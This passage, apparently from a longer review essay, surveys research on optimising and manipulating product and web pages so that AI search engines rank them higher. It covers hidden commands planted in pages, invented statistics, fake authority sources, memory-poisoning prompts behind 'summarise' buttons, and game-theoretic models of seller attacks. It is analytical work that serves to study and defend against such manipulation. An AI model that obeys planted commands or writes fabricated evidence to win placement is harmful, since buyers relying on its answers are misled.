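| Dated 2026 instead of 2019 | 14 to over 10,000 | A new date |
| States a price | 6.3 to over 10,000 | A false price, which the buyer would notice at checkout |
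| Gives specifications | 8.6 to over 10,000 | Invented figures |
| Supports claims with evidence | 2.1 to over 10,000 | An invented test or certificate |
| Confident instead of hedged | 2.7 to 754 | Fewer qualifiers |
| Free of contradictions | 1.7 to 4.1 | Consistent falsehoods |
| In sections instead of dense paragraphs | 0.8 to 1.7 | Nothing worth faking |

Relevance and position matter most, and both limit how much a seller can achieve through wording. The topic test was easy to pass because the losing review discussed unrelated products. Position depends mainly on the retriever and the reranker. The paper's text gives price and date values above 100 in every model, but its table has much lower values for several models.

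Most of the other rewarded features do go with quality under ordinary conditions. A page with a recent date, full specifications and test results is usually more helpful than one without them. But a model reading the page can't directly check that the page was updated or the tests were run, and a seller can change a date in a second. Confidence is an even worse signal, because an honest author who is unsure should hedge. However, the hedged reviews in the experiment were rather clumsy, with phrases such as "might possibly deliver cleaning", so a sensible qualification may be penalized less.

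In all six models, internal contradictions hurt a review surprisingly little, less than leaving out the price did. Martinez reports a similar finding by Wan and colleagues, whose models relied more on whether a page addressed the question directly than on signs of credibility such as scientific references. Relevance is therefore partly a proxy too, since a false page can answer a question directly.

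### Invented figures in product listings

Product listings allow a cleaner test than web pages because a product's data sheet establishes which claims are true. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) collected 13,746 shopping requests from a Reddit forum about durable goods and paired each with ten Amazon listings. In 2,000 test cases, a model rewrote one randomly chosen listing without seeing the request, and five models ranked the ten listings before and after the rewrite.

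Asking a model to rewrite a listing's description so that it would rank higher raised the listing by an average of 0.56 places with GPT-5 and 0.57 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o-mini's rewrites made listings rank lower. The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 fifteen prompts that were more specific, and eleven did worse than the simple request. Advertising language lowered a listing by 1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on the ranker.

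When another model repeatedly revised the recipes based on their results, all fifteen moved towards similar advice: match buyers' wording, make the text easy to scan and keep the facts. Even the best revised recipe gained only about 0.3 places across the five rankers. C-SEO Bench, another test of such rewriting, also found few reliable gains.

All five rankers had an instruction to mark down descriptions that looked misleading. Bagga and colleagues also tried manipulative recipes, including fake awards, invented testimonials and precise but fabricated statistics. The more often the rankers flagged a recipe, the worse it tended to do. An optimizer that started from extreme superlatives and tried to avoid the flags ended up with a "neutral and trustworthy tone" and small gains. Bagga and colleagues conclude that gains came from better content rather than manipulation. That conclusion goes a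 little too far, because a ranker that reads only the listing can penalize a claim for how it sounds but often cannot check whether it is true, so a false claim of a ten-hour battery might pass if it is calmly worded.

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, published pages for 80 fictional brands. Each brand had six products with the same specifications but different descriptions and reviews, one version being the original and the other five coming from different rewriting methods. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok received the page addresses and ranked the pages, so the test covers reading and ranking but not retrieval. The researchers checked some claims against the specifications.

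One method, CORE, repeatedly revises a text according to how models rank it. When the products' prices differed only slightly, CORE's version came first for 66% to 76% of brands, while the original came first for at most 10%. Text alone can therefore decide first place between otherwise identical products. CORE had some advantages in this contest because its last revisions used ChatGPT's own rankings and three of the researchers had helped to develop it. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same texts without web access, ranked CORE's version last on average and most often chose the original. When prices were equal, reversing the order of the links raised CORE's share of first places on ChatGPT from 74% to 94%.

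Another method instructed the rewriting model to add compelling statistics, which could be hypothetical. An automated checker compared the descriptions with the product specifications. It flagged all 80 descriptions produced by this method, for claims such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". Such a figure is fabricated evidence, and therefore manipulation, even when nothing in the data sheet contradicts it. The checker flagged only two of the 80 descriptions written with E-GEO's recipe.

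The invented statistics improved the pages' rankings. In the first run, when product names revealed which method had written each page, ChatGPT ranked pages with invented statistics 3.1 out of six on average, behind E-GEO's at 2.5. When the researchers replaced the names with neutral ones, pages with invented statistics averaged 2.5, ahead of E-GEO's at 2.9 and the original at 5.8. The run with neutral names is the fairer test of the text, although it covers only one engine.

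E-GEO's pages are an imperfect stand-in for honest ones. Every method also rewrote the customer reviews, which a real seller could not honestly do, and the checker covered only numbers in the descriptions. The result still suggests that a page with an invented figure can beat one that rewrites the same facts more carefully. It does not show whether the invented figure would beat a better product, because all six products had the same specifications.

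## What happens when every competitor optimises

Most experiments on AI search rewrite one page and leave competing pages unchanged. But if agents copy whatever works, their competitors will soon use the same methods. Premise 3 then depends partly on whether a ranking signal still indicates quality after everyone has learned to produce it.

### Congestion, zero-sum contests, equilibrium and homogenization

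Suppose ten similar bicycle lights compete for placement, and listings written with a new method always rank above those written without it. The order within each group is random.

| Listings that use the method | Their average place | Average place of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 9 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 5.5 | – |

The first seller to adopt the method gains 4.5 places, but once all ten have adopted it, the average listing is back where it started. This is an example of congestion, in which a method helps each user less as more competitors use it. The contest is also zero-sum, because a listing can move up only if others move down. Congestion doesn't require a zero-sum contest. For example, each extra car on a busy road slows the other drivers, which increases the total delay.

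The incentive to adopt the method doesn't weaken as more sellers use it, even though the gain from using it disappears. If nine sellers use the method, the tenth is in last place, and adopting it would move that seller up by 4.5 places on average, as much as the first adopter gained. Under the replicator rule, a strategy spreads according to how its users do compared with non-users, so selection for a method can stay strong until everyone has it.

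Full adoption is an equilibrium here, meaning that no seller can do better by changing only its own strategy. Homogenization, in which competing texts come to resemble one another, can happen with or without an equilibrium. Sellers could all follow the same fashions and rewrite their listings every week without reaching an equilibrium, or they could reach one by settling into different niches.

Only placement is zero-sum in this example. If all ten sellers added a battery life, their average placement would stay the same, but buyers would choose better if the figures were accurate and worse if they were invented.

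### Gains at different adoption rates

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured how the gains from rewriting depend on the adoption rate, the share of competitors that use a given method. The benchmark has about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents in six domains. A model recommends items from a list in three of them (retail products, video games and books) and answers from retrieved texts in the other three (web questions, news and debates). GPT-4o-mini rewrote the documents. It and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both small models from 2024, wrote the answers. A method counted as successful if the model cited the rewritten document earlier than it had cited the original.

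Even when only one competitor used them, most methods did not significantly improve a document's position. With GPT-4o-mini, only three of 54 combinations of method and domain produced a statistically significant improvement, and with Haiku none did. Adding a summary at the top of a document moved it up by 0.36 places in retail and 0.24 in video games, and a rewrite that combined several methods gained 0.18 places in retail. These averages combine larger gains and losses. In retail, the summary raised 26% of products, lowered 13% and left 61% where they were. Adding statistics, which had worked well in Aggarwal and colleagues' original experiment, lowered documents by 0.8 places in debates. The two experiments measured different things, and a model can write more about a source without citing it any earlier.

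Moving a document to the best position in the model's input raised its ranking far more than any rewriting did. With GPT-4o-mini, the move gained between 0.7 and 2.8 places, depending on the domain.

Puerto and colleagues then raised the adoption rate from 10% to 100% for the two methods that had worked. The average gain per adopter fell steadily towards zero. It must be zero at full adoption, because the average place in a ranking of ten is always 5.5. They compared adopters with the original ranking, in which nobody had optimised, so their results don't show what a seller loses by leaving its text alone while its rivals optimise.

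Sourirajan and colleagues measured this loss in an August 2026 study. Each question had five pages, and they optimized up to four of the target page's rivals. They used a mix of methods: random combinations, added quotations and the rewriting system AutoGEO. Scores were position-adjusted shares of the answer, so five equally visible pages would get 20% each.

When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote the answers, an unoptimized page got 20.0% if no rival had optimized and an average of 18.0% across the five adoption rates. With all four rivals optimized, even a page that used a single method got less than 20.0%. But using a method was still better than doing nothing. Adding statistics put a page about 3 points ahead of an unoptimized one when no rival had optimized, and an average of 3.7 points ahead across the adoption rates. With Llama 3.3 writing the answers, those leads were 2.2 and 2.1 points.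 As in the example of the ten listings, sellers gain little by optimizing together, but each would lose by stopping.

The model that Sourirajan and colleagues trained to choose methods for each page also takes the rival pages as input, so it can pick a combination that stands out among them. A page that used the model's choices had a share only 11.4% lower against four optimized rivals than against none. However, the rivals in this test could not use the same model. If all five pages had used it, their average share would again have been 20%.

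This adviser's rewrites strayed far from their sources. On a ten-point scale, a model rated the faithfulness of untouched pages at 8.29 and that of the rewritten ones at 4.90. The lower score doesn't show that the new material was false, because the rating can't distinguish an invention from a true addition, and the rewriting prompts forbade invented quotations, sources and numbers. Pages could also gain visibility without such changes. When no rival had optimized, cutting a page to about half its length raised its share to 23.4% and kept faithfulness at 7.99, both better than the results of adding quotations.

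### Imitation in repeated ranking games

Oren Kurland, Moshe Tennenholtz and their colleagues study what they call competitive search, in which competitors, unlike those in the earlier tests, react to the results of the last round. In their ranking games, several authors compete to rank well for the same query. In every round, the authors revise their documents, an undisclosed function ranks them, and each author sees the ranking and the others' texts.

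Competing authors don't know the ranking function, so past rankings are their only evidence of what it rewards, and the obvious strategy is to imitate the top-ranked document. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier work by Raifer and colleagues, who showed that imitating past winners can lead to an equilibrium.

Competitors who imitate a top-ranked document can copy features that did not earn it that rank. In *Driving the Herd* (2021), Goren and colleagues held ranking competitions between students and planted a top-ranked document that did not contain the query's words. The students knew that search engines usually reward those words, but they concluded from the planted document that this one did not, and removed the words from their own documents. The ranking function did reward the words, and some of the students dropped in the ranking. Students began to restore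 the words in the last round or two. A false claim could spread in the same way if it appeared in the listing of a famous brand that ranked first for other reasons. The rankings would give imitators a reason to drop the claim only if it hurt their placement.

Imitation can also narrow the range of subjects that authors cover. Ranking documents by probable relevance serves users well when the set of documents is fixed, but Ben Basat and colleagues proved that it is no longer optimal once authors respond, because topical diversity falls in the long run. If most people who search for "lamp" want a desk lamp, a publisher that knows a lot about camping lamps has a reason to write about desk lamps instead. Ranking for variety can counteract this, but *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Madmon, 2026) finds a trade-off between diverse results and a stable set of documents.

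Competitions between students are slow and expensive to run, so Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues built a simulator, first called CSP and later LEMSS, in which language models write the documents. They compared 30-round games among four Llama 3.1 agents with seven-round games among four students. In both, the winning documents became more alike over time, but the agents' documents were more similar to one another than the students'. After seven rounds, the students' games had an average of 3.8 distinct documents out of four, while the agents' games had 3.75 or 3.6, depending on the prompt. Gemma 2 agents copied much more. In games with five of them, only about 2.5 of the five documents were distinct at the end.

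The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between agents and people. All the agents in a game used the same model and differed only in an assigned persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor, whereas the students were four different people. Sellers using a variety of models might produce more varied texts, though real sellers may well rely on the same few.

Changing the ranking function had almost no effect on how similar the documents became. Changing the model had the largest effect, followed by changing the prompt. Some of this convergence may therefore come from how the models write by default rather than from what the ranking function scores highly.

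The agents' documents remained good even as they became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 3, human judges rated the quality of the agents' winning documents at 2.3 to 2.7 and the students' at 2.05 to 2.15. Quality declined marginally in the longer games with five agents. When Mordo and colleagues told the agents not to copy, the documents became more varied, but their quality and relevance were lower in most rounds.

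### Training an agent on rankings

A developer can also use rankings to change the model itself. Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *RLRF*, short for reinforcement learning from ranker feedback, did this with four small open models. Their training loop has four steps:

1. For each of 450 queries, the model writes several competing documents.
2. A ranker puts them in order.
3. The top and bottom documents become a preference pair, in which the top one is the better answer to the prompt.
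4. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to write documents like the top one and less likely to write documents like the bottom one.

For the last step they used a variant of direct preference optimization, which minimizes this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(top)/π₀(top)] − β · log[π(bottom)/π₀(bottom)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a document, and π₀ is the probability that the original model assigned to it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.1, controls how strongly the preferences count. The loss falls if the top document becomes more likely than it was, or the bottom one less likely. The documents' order is the only information about their merits, so if a false document ranks above a true one, training favours the false one.

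The researchers produced the competing documents in two ways. In one, the model wrote five variations on its own document, without any rivals. In the other, five copies of the model played a simulated ranking game, and the pair of documents came from an early round. The researchers then entered each trained agent in 50 new games of 30 rounds against four untrained agents. With five agents in each game, a typical agent would win 20% of the rounds.

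| Model and source of training pairs | Rounds won against other models | Rounds won against untrained copies of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, variations without rivals | 29% | 58% |
| Mistral, simulated games | 60% | 75% |
| Gemma 2, simulated games | 34% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5, simulated games | 33% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1, simulated games | 24% | 59% |

Mistral was the weakest of the four before training. Practice against rivals doubled its success against other models, which suggests that learning what ranks well is only part of the skill. Llama gained much less, and the best untrained agent in its mixed games won as often as Llama did.

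Some of the agents' skill carried over to rankers they had not trained on. A Mistral agent trained on the ranker Contriever won 44% to 58% of rounds under three others. An agent trained on the ranker E5 won only 27% to 29% under unfamiliar rankers, and under one of them its lead over the best untrained agent was not significant. A seller agent could therefore practise on a public ranker before competing on a private one, but the benefit would depend heavily on which public ranker it used.

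At first, human judges rated the best Mistral agent's documents more relevant than an untrained rival's, with scores of 2.73 and 1.83 on a scale from 0 to 3. By round 30 of the games against other models, the rival had caught up, and the scores were 2.80 and 2.77. Yet the trained agent still won 66% of the games in that round, while the untrained one won 6%. The ranker apparently kept rewarding something that made little difference to relevance, which supports premise 3. The support is limited, because the judges could only call a document relevant or irrelevant and would have missed finer differences.

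As in Sourirajan and colleagues' study, the documents drifted from their originals. Mordo and colleagues checked this in a separate one-round test, using a model to count how many sentences followed from the original document. The normalized score was 0.79 for students, 0.41 for the trained Mistral agent and 0.35 for the untrained one. The drift was therefore present before training, and it may reflect the models' small size. An untrained Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters scored 0.94 and moved up the ranking slightly further than the trained Mistral agent.

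### When adaptation settles

After many rounds, both the trained and the untrained agents made few changes to their documents. They don't seem to have reached an equilibrium, though, because an agent that wins 6% of the time could probably do better by copying the winner.

Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, study mathematically what happens if publishers take every improvement they can find. In their July 2026 model, each document is a point in space, and its publisher earns

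payoff = share of citations − λ × distance from the original document

The second term penalises a publisher for moving away from what it wanted to write, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A generative engine builds an answer from the documents and its own knowledge, then gives more credit to documents that are closer to the answer. One publisher at a time makes any change that raises its payoff. Since the answer depends on the documents, each change can also alter the answer that the other publishers are trying to get close to.

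Whether this process ends depends on how the engine divides the credit. If the closest document gets all of it, the process rarely ends. Suppose two publishers keep overtaking each other by moving slightly closer to the answer. Eventually one of them would have to distort its page more than the citation is worth, so it gives up and restores its original text. The other can now keep the citation with a less distorted page, so it moves back too, and then the first can overtake it again without much distortion. In simulations with five publishers, almost no contest under this rule settled within 1,000 steps.

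A softer rule makes each share proportional to e^(−βd), where d is the document's distance from the answer and β sets how sharply credit falls with distance. With β at 1, two documents at distances of 0.1 and 0.2 would get 52.5% and 47.5% of the credit, so a small move earns little extra credit. All the simulations under this rule settled when the engine used every document, but settling isn't guaranteed in general. If β is high enough, the rule resembles winner-takes-all, and Dekel and colleagues prove that publishers can then keep making profitable changes forever.

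They do prove that contests settle under a third rule, in which a document's share falls linearly as its distance from the answer grows relative to that of the others. If the engine uses all the documents, the contest is a potential game, which means that when a publisher gains from changing its document, a single quantity called the potential rises by the same amount. The potential has an upper limit, so publishers must eventually run out of changes that gain them more than some fixed small amount. The guarantee fails if the engine retrieves only some of the documents.

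Most commercial engines retrieve only some documents, and a buyer agent often gives the whole sale to one seller. The model therefore suggests that sellers in such markets may keep rewriting indefinitely. An equilibrium may also fail to exist when competitors target several queries at once, as *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) proves.

A settled market can be worse for users. In most of the simulations, winner-takes-all produced more relevant answers and citations than the two gentler rules, though publishers had to make larger changes to their documents. The exception was an engine that built its answers only from the publishers' documents, where winner-takes-all made the answers less relevant. These results don't depend on whether the documents are true, because a true document and a false one at the same point would get the same share.

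### Ranking features and quality over 20 rounds

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, tested whether the features that a ranker rewards remain a guide to quality while publishers chase them. They took documents from C-SEO Bench, with 20 queries from each of its six domains, and repeated a four-stage loop for 20 rounds:

1. Rank: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents for each query five times in shuffled order, and the results are averaged.
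2. Discriminate: a statistical model compares the top 10% of documents with the rest on 25 features, such as length, number of paragraphs, citations and similarity to the query. It picks the five that best predict success.
3. Rewrite: GPT-5.4-mini rewrites about 29% of the other documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average. It has instructions to preserve the facts and invent nothing.
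4. Evaluate: at the start and every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores each document from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The main result is a rank correlation between how closely a document matches the winners' profile and its quality score. It would be 1 if both measures ranked the documents in the same order and 0 if the two rankings were unrelated.

| Domain | Correlation, start and round 20 | Mean quality, start and round 20 |
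|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 to 0.063 | 3.51 to 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 to 0.062 | 2.27 to 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 to 0.004 | 3.02 to 2.84 |
| Web questions | 0.202 to 0.095 | 2.91 to 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 to 0.060 | 2.20 to 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 to 0.039 | 3.03 to 3.03 |

The correlation fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average, while mean quality hardly changed. Both can happen because a signal can lose its value without any document getting worse. Suppose good pages tend to have short paragraphs, and people with mediocre pages then split up their paragraphs too. All the pages are as good as before, but paragraph length no longer helps to tell the good ones from the mediocre ones.

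Any rewriting might weaken the correlation, so Gao and colleagues ran a control in three domains with randomly chosen target features. The correlation changed by +0.001 in retail, +0.014 in debate and −0.036 in news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main experiment. This suggests that optimising for the ranking weakened the correlation more than rewriting alone did. The debate comparison is weak, though, because the control there started with a correlation of 0.009, so there was almost no correlation to weaken.

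The experiment gives modest support to one part of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less informative when people aim for it. The correlations were weak from the start and fluctuated. In news, the correlation was higher in round 15 than at the beginning, then fell to its lowest point in round 20. There is little sign that quality itself got worse, as the service did in the call-centre example, although the books lost 0.18 points of quality. The correlation uses resemblance to the winners' profile rather than the ranker's actual order, so its decline doesn't show that the ranker chose worse documents.

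The documents in CHASE hardly became more alike, although the H stands for homogenization, and retail documents became slightly more varied. The rewriting model received target values for features rather than the winning texts, so it could match a winner's paragraph count without copying its sentences. The simulated authors in LEMSS could read the winning documents and sometimes copied them outright. How much competing texts converge may therefore depend on what sellers can see of one another's texts.

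The congestion, imitation and weaker link between ranking features and quality in these experiments can all arise among sellers who tell the truth. But repeated rewriting can introduce false claims even if nobody asks for them. Gao and colleagues had another model check 3,472 rewrites, and it found fabricated content in 3.4% of them, although the rewriting model had been told to invent nothing. A document that never reached the top 10% would be rewritten about six times in 20 rounds. If each rewrite independently carried that 3.4% risk, the chance of at least one fabrication would be about 18%.

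Once every seller has clear headings and a good summary, a listing needs something else to rank above its rivals. That could be a better battery, but an invented test result might also work until rivals invented their own. Puerto and colleagues tested only legitimate rewriting, but they cite work by Nestaas and colleagues in which sellers who attack the ranking model end up in a prisoner's dilemma.

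## Where optimisation becomes manipulation

An AI search engine reads both a clear summary and an invented test result as text on a page. Martinez points out that helpful rewriting, adversarial text and hidden commands all change what the engine reads to gain visibility. That aim therefore cannot separate acceptable optimisation from manipulation. Under Martinez's four tests, an acceptable rewrite must preserve the meaning, offer evidence that readers can check, contain no hidden instructions and disclose its commercial interest.

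### The tests applied to hard cases

Martinez names invented testimonials and instructions to favour a brand as clear violations. Other cases are harder to judge.

| Case | Meaning | Evidence | Instructions | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but one-sided comparison | Passes unless it drops a qualification | Passes | Passes | Passes if the seller's name is on it |
| Company's own "best of" list | Depends on the claims | Fails if it cites tests that nobody ran | Passes | Fails if the company hides its stake |
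| Paid mention | Depends on the claims | Depends on the claims | Passes | Fails without a label |
| Invented review | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Command to the model | May pass | May pass | Fails | Usually fails |

Suppose a product page compares the seller's bicycle light with a rival's on price and battery life, where the seller's is better, but omits that only the rival's is waterproof. Every statement is true and easy to check, so the page passes. If the seller had cut a mention of waterproofing from an earlier version, the page would arguably fail the test of meaning because it had lost a qualification, even though the buyer is equally misinformed in both cases.

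Software companies often publish lists of the best products in their own category. Two marketing firms, Minuttia and Convex Works, put 18,084 questions about software to Google Search and five AI services for their *Self-Promotional Content Data Study*. Between 34% and 47% of the lists cited in the answers were self-promotional. Of these, 87% ranked the vendor's own product first, and only 16% clearly disclosed the vendor's role. A careful visitor to the vendor's site can guess who wrote the ranking, but someone who reads it in an AI answer may not be able to.

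A paid mention can distort a ranking even if it is entirely true. Suppose a cycling blogger takes $200 to recommend the light and correctly reports a six-hour battery life. If the payment isn't disclosed, the recommendation looks like an independent opinion, and a ranker that gives extra weight to independent opinions will give it too much.

Text written for machines is not always a violation. For example, a shop may publish a data file that informs AI agents of its products' prices and dimensions.

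A ranker can often apply the instructions test by reading the page, because a command is in the page's code even when people cannot see it. The other tests depend on facts outside the page, such as who paid for a mention.

### The fictitious camera

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, built web pages for fictitious cameras and asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search assistant, to choose between them and real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the fictitious cameras in 34.0% of cases. When their pages contained a hidden command, the rate rose to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

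An attack could also work by hurting a competitor. Bing always recommended both of two fictitious cameras until one camera's page included an attack. Bing then recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other, because it recommended the other less often than before.

A seller could also plant the command on an unrelated page. This worked on Bing in at most 25% of attempts, compared with 95% to 100% for direct attacks. But in 80% of the successful cases, the answer did not mention the page that held the command, so the seller could plausibly deny any part in it.

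Some attacks contained no command. When models chose among software tools, ordinary praise did not help a tool, but extremely exaggerated claims about it or its competitors did. Nestaas and colleagues also found that models favoured text that closely matched the user's request. If people search for "the best and cheapest smartphone", a shop that describes its phones in those words may be recommended even if the description is false. Conventional search optimisation also encourages publishers to match users' wording, so an engine could treat the page as manipulation only if it had information about the phones.

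The results apply to the systems of 2024, and Microsoft began adding protections after the researchers reported the problem. The requests also made the attacks easier by telling the engines to search the researchers' own website. In one test without that instruction, a claim planted on the laboratory's GitHub page still appeared in answers from Bing and Perplexity, another AI search engine.

### When several sellers attack

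Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among four competing products and varied how many of the product pages contained attacks. A seller did better by attacking than by abstaining, however many rivals attacked. But when attacks were common, the engines recommended every product less often than when nobody attacked. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models behind Perplexity, often made no recommendation when several pages contained attacks. The average seller therefore lost, whereas the average placement stays the same when many sellers optimise honestly.

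This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by harming the other, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models it with two sellers who share a market worth 1 in each period. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. If only one attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, the sellers split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its value, because the engine's answers have become less useful. The possible payoffs are:

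- both refrain: R = 1/2
- attack while the rival refrains: T = p + (1 − p)/2 − c
- refrain while the rival attacks: S = (1 − p)/2
- both attack: Q = βp²/2 + p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 − c

Suppose attacks succeed 60% of the time and cost 0.05, and β is 0.5. The seller in the left-hand column then earns:

| | Rival refrains | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Seller refrains | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Seller attacks | 0.75 | 0.36 |

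Attacking pays more in both columns, so in a single round both sellers attack and earn 0.36 each, though they could have had 0.50.

If the sellers meet again and again, the threat of retaliation can keep them honest. Hu's main case assumes that both refrain until one of them attacks, after which both attack forever. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Permanent restraint is worth

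R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

and attacking first is worth

T + δQ + δ²Q + … = T + δQ / (1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δQ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δQ, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − Q)

In the example, the threshold is (0.75 − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.36), or about 0.64. An established brand that expects to sell lights for years could easily meet it, but a shop that plans to close next month and reopen under another name would not.

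Cheap attacks make restraint harder to sustain. Hu reports that model fees in an earlier set of attack experiments ranged from about $15 to $450, depending on the provider. In a market worth $10,000 per period, a $50 attack costs 0.005 of the market's value instead of 0.05, which raises the threshold in the example to 0.76. If sellers have different attack costs, whether cooperation survives depends on the seller with the lowest cost.

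### Why a partial defence can backfire

It seems obvious that making attacks less successful should make them less tempting. Hu shows that this can be wrong. In his model, the gain from attacking first, compared with permanent restraint, is

gain = [(1 − δ)p − δ(1 − β)p² − 2c] / [2(1 − δ)]

The term with p reflects the initial advantage over an unprepared rival. The term with p² reflects the later damage to the market, which happens only when both attacks succeed. A defence that lowers p reduces the advantage, but it also makes retaliation less destructive.

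With the same cost and the same β as before, and a discount factor of 0.6, the gains are:

| Attack success rate | Gain from attacking first |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.000 |
| 80% | +0.035 |
| 67% | +0.042 |
| 50% | +0.031 |
| 33% | 0.000 |
| 20% | −0.040 |

If attacks always succeed, attacking is worth no more than restraint, but a defence that lowers the success rate to 67% makes attacking the better choice.

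Capping the success rate of attacks can also have no effect. Suppose sellers can choose how effective an attack to build, at the same cost. A cap of 80% wouldn't change their choice, because their best option is an attack that works 67% of the time. The cap has to be below 67% to reduce the temptation and no higher than 33% to remove it. Stronger defences may achieve this. Martinez describes one by Zheng and colleagues that reduced the success of some attacks by up to about 80%, and a fall from 100% to 20% would be enough in this example. But Hu shows that weak attacks can remain profitable even at very low success rates if they cost almost nothing.

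These results depend on strong assumptions. The two sellers are identical, offer interchangeable products and always find out whether the other has attacked. Real sellers have many rivals and usually see only the resulting rankings. Hu notes that such uncertainty would make cooperation harder, so real sellers are probably less likely to hold back than the model predicts. The model also assumes extreme punishment. If the rival retaliates only once, as in a strategy called tit for tat, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.64 to 0.83.

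The discount factor matters only to sellers who consider future profits. An agent that copies whatever sold best last week ignores future profits. In any week when some sellers attack and others refrain, the attackers earn more, so copying would spread the attack even among sellers who would all be better off without it.

### Commands fail where fabricated evidence works

More recent models are much better at ignoring planted commands. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them as search agents on 44 questions that called for recommendations on health, finance, legal matters and consumer technology. The researchers took real Google results and replaced the first one or the first three with material that promoted a chosen brand. They counted an attack as successful if another model judged that the answer recommended the brand.

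| Class of attack | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden commands | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Search preview that differs from the page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Hidden false facts | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Page posing as an authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Several sources that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| False authority that other planted pages cite | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash recommended the planted brand in 31.4% of attacks, GPT-5.4-mini in 0.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Attacks worked more often when more distinct sources supported the brand, but repeating the same source made no difference. Giving weight to agreement is sensible if the sources are independent, but one seller agent can write all of them.

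Models that resisted manipulation in one setting did not always judge well in another. In a small additional test on software add-ons for AI agents, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 cases. Sonnet 4.6 rejected OpenClaw, a legitimate agent framework, in eight of ten cases that involved no attack.

A command can even harm the product it promotes. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds, four of them about the brand Edifier, and recorded how often an Edifier product was among the top two recommendations. Adding a command to one Edifier document raised the rate from 17% to 40% with GPT-4o-mini but lowered it from 54% to 8% with Claude Opus 4.6. When the document also contained false claims of authority and other persuasive additions, Opus never recommended the brand in 50 trials. With the document removed, Opus's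 rate was 28%, so the attack also weakened the effect of the three honest documents about the brand.

A seller facing Opus has no prisoner's dilemma over commands, because using them is worse for the seller than restraint, even if the rival refrains. But Paeng notes that somebody could exploit Opus's reaction by planting a command in a competitor's documents.

Persuasion without commands still helped. With emotional stories, claims to be the latest product and a false claim to be number one, Edifier's rate rose from 26% to 70% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It rose from 54% to 66% with Opus, although a difference that small could easily be due to chance in 50 trials. An agent that tested many rewrites against such models would learn to leave out commands but could also learn to invent experts.

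### Manipulation of live services

Paeng, like Chen and colleagues, gave the planted text directly to the models, whereas in a real attack the system must first find it. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) included this step. The researchers invented ten harmless topics, such as fictitious products and places, and published a post about each on three public platforms. They then asked ten live AI search services three questions per topic every day for a week. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post. Nine of the ten topics appeared within two days, and the systems seem to have misread the name of the tenth.

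Results varied widely around that average. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that four tools that search the English-language web cited an invented concept, but most of the other topics failed on those tools. Invented topics are also unusually easy targets because no legitimate page competes with them. A false claim about a popular bicycle light would have to outrank the maker's page and hundreds of reviews.

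The journalist Thomas Germain exploited a similar gap. In the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), he describes publishing a single page, with no hidden commands, that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that does not exist. In less than 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating the claim.

Companies have tried to influence what assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 real businesses, in industries that included health and finance. The businesses had put the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. When a user clicked, the assistant also received an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft traced the practice to free, ready-made tools that people could add to their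 websites.

Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and some earlier attacks on Microsoft's Copilot no longer worked. The tactic's spread therefore only partly supports premise 2. A strategy can spread because someone advertises a convenient tool for it, even if nobody has checked that it wins placement.

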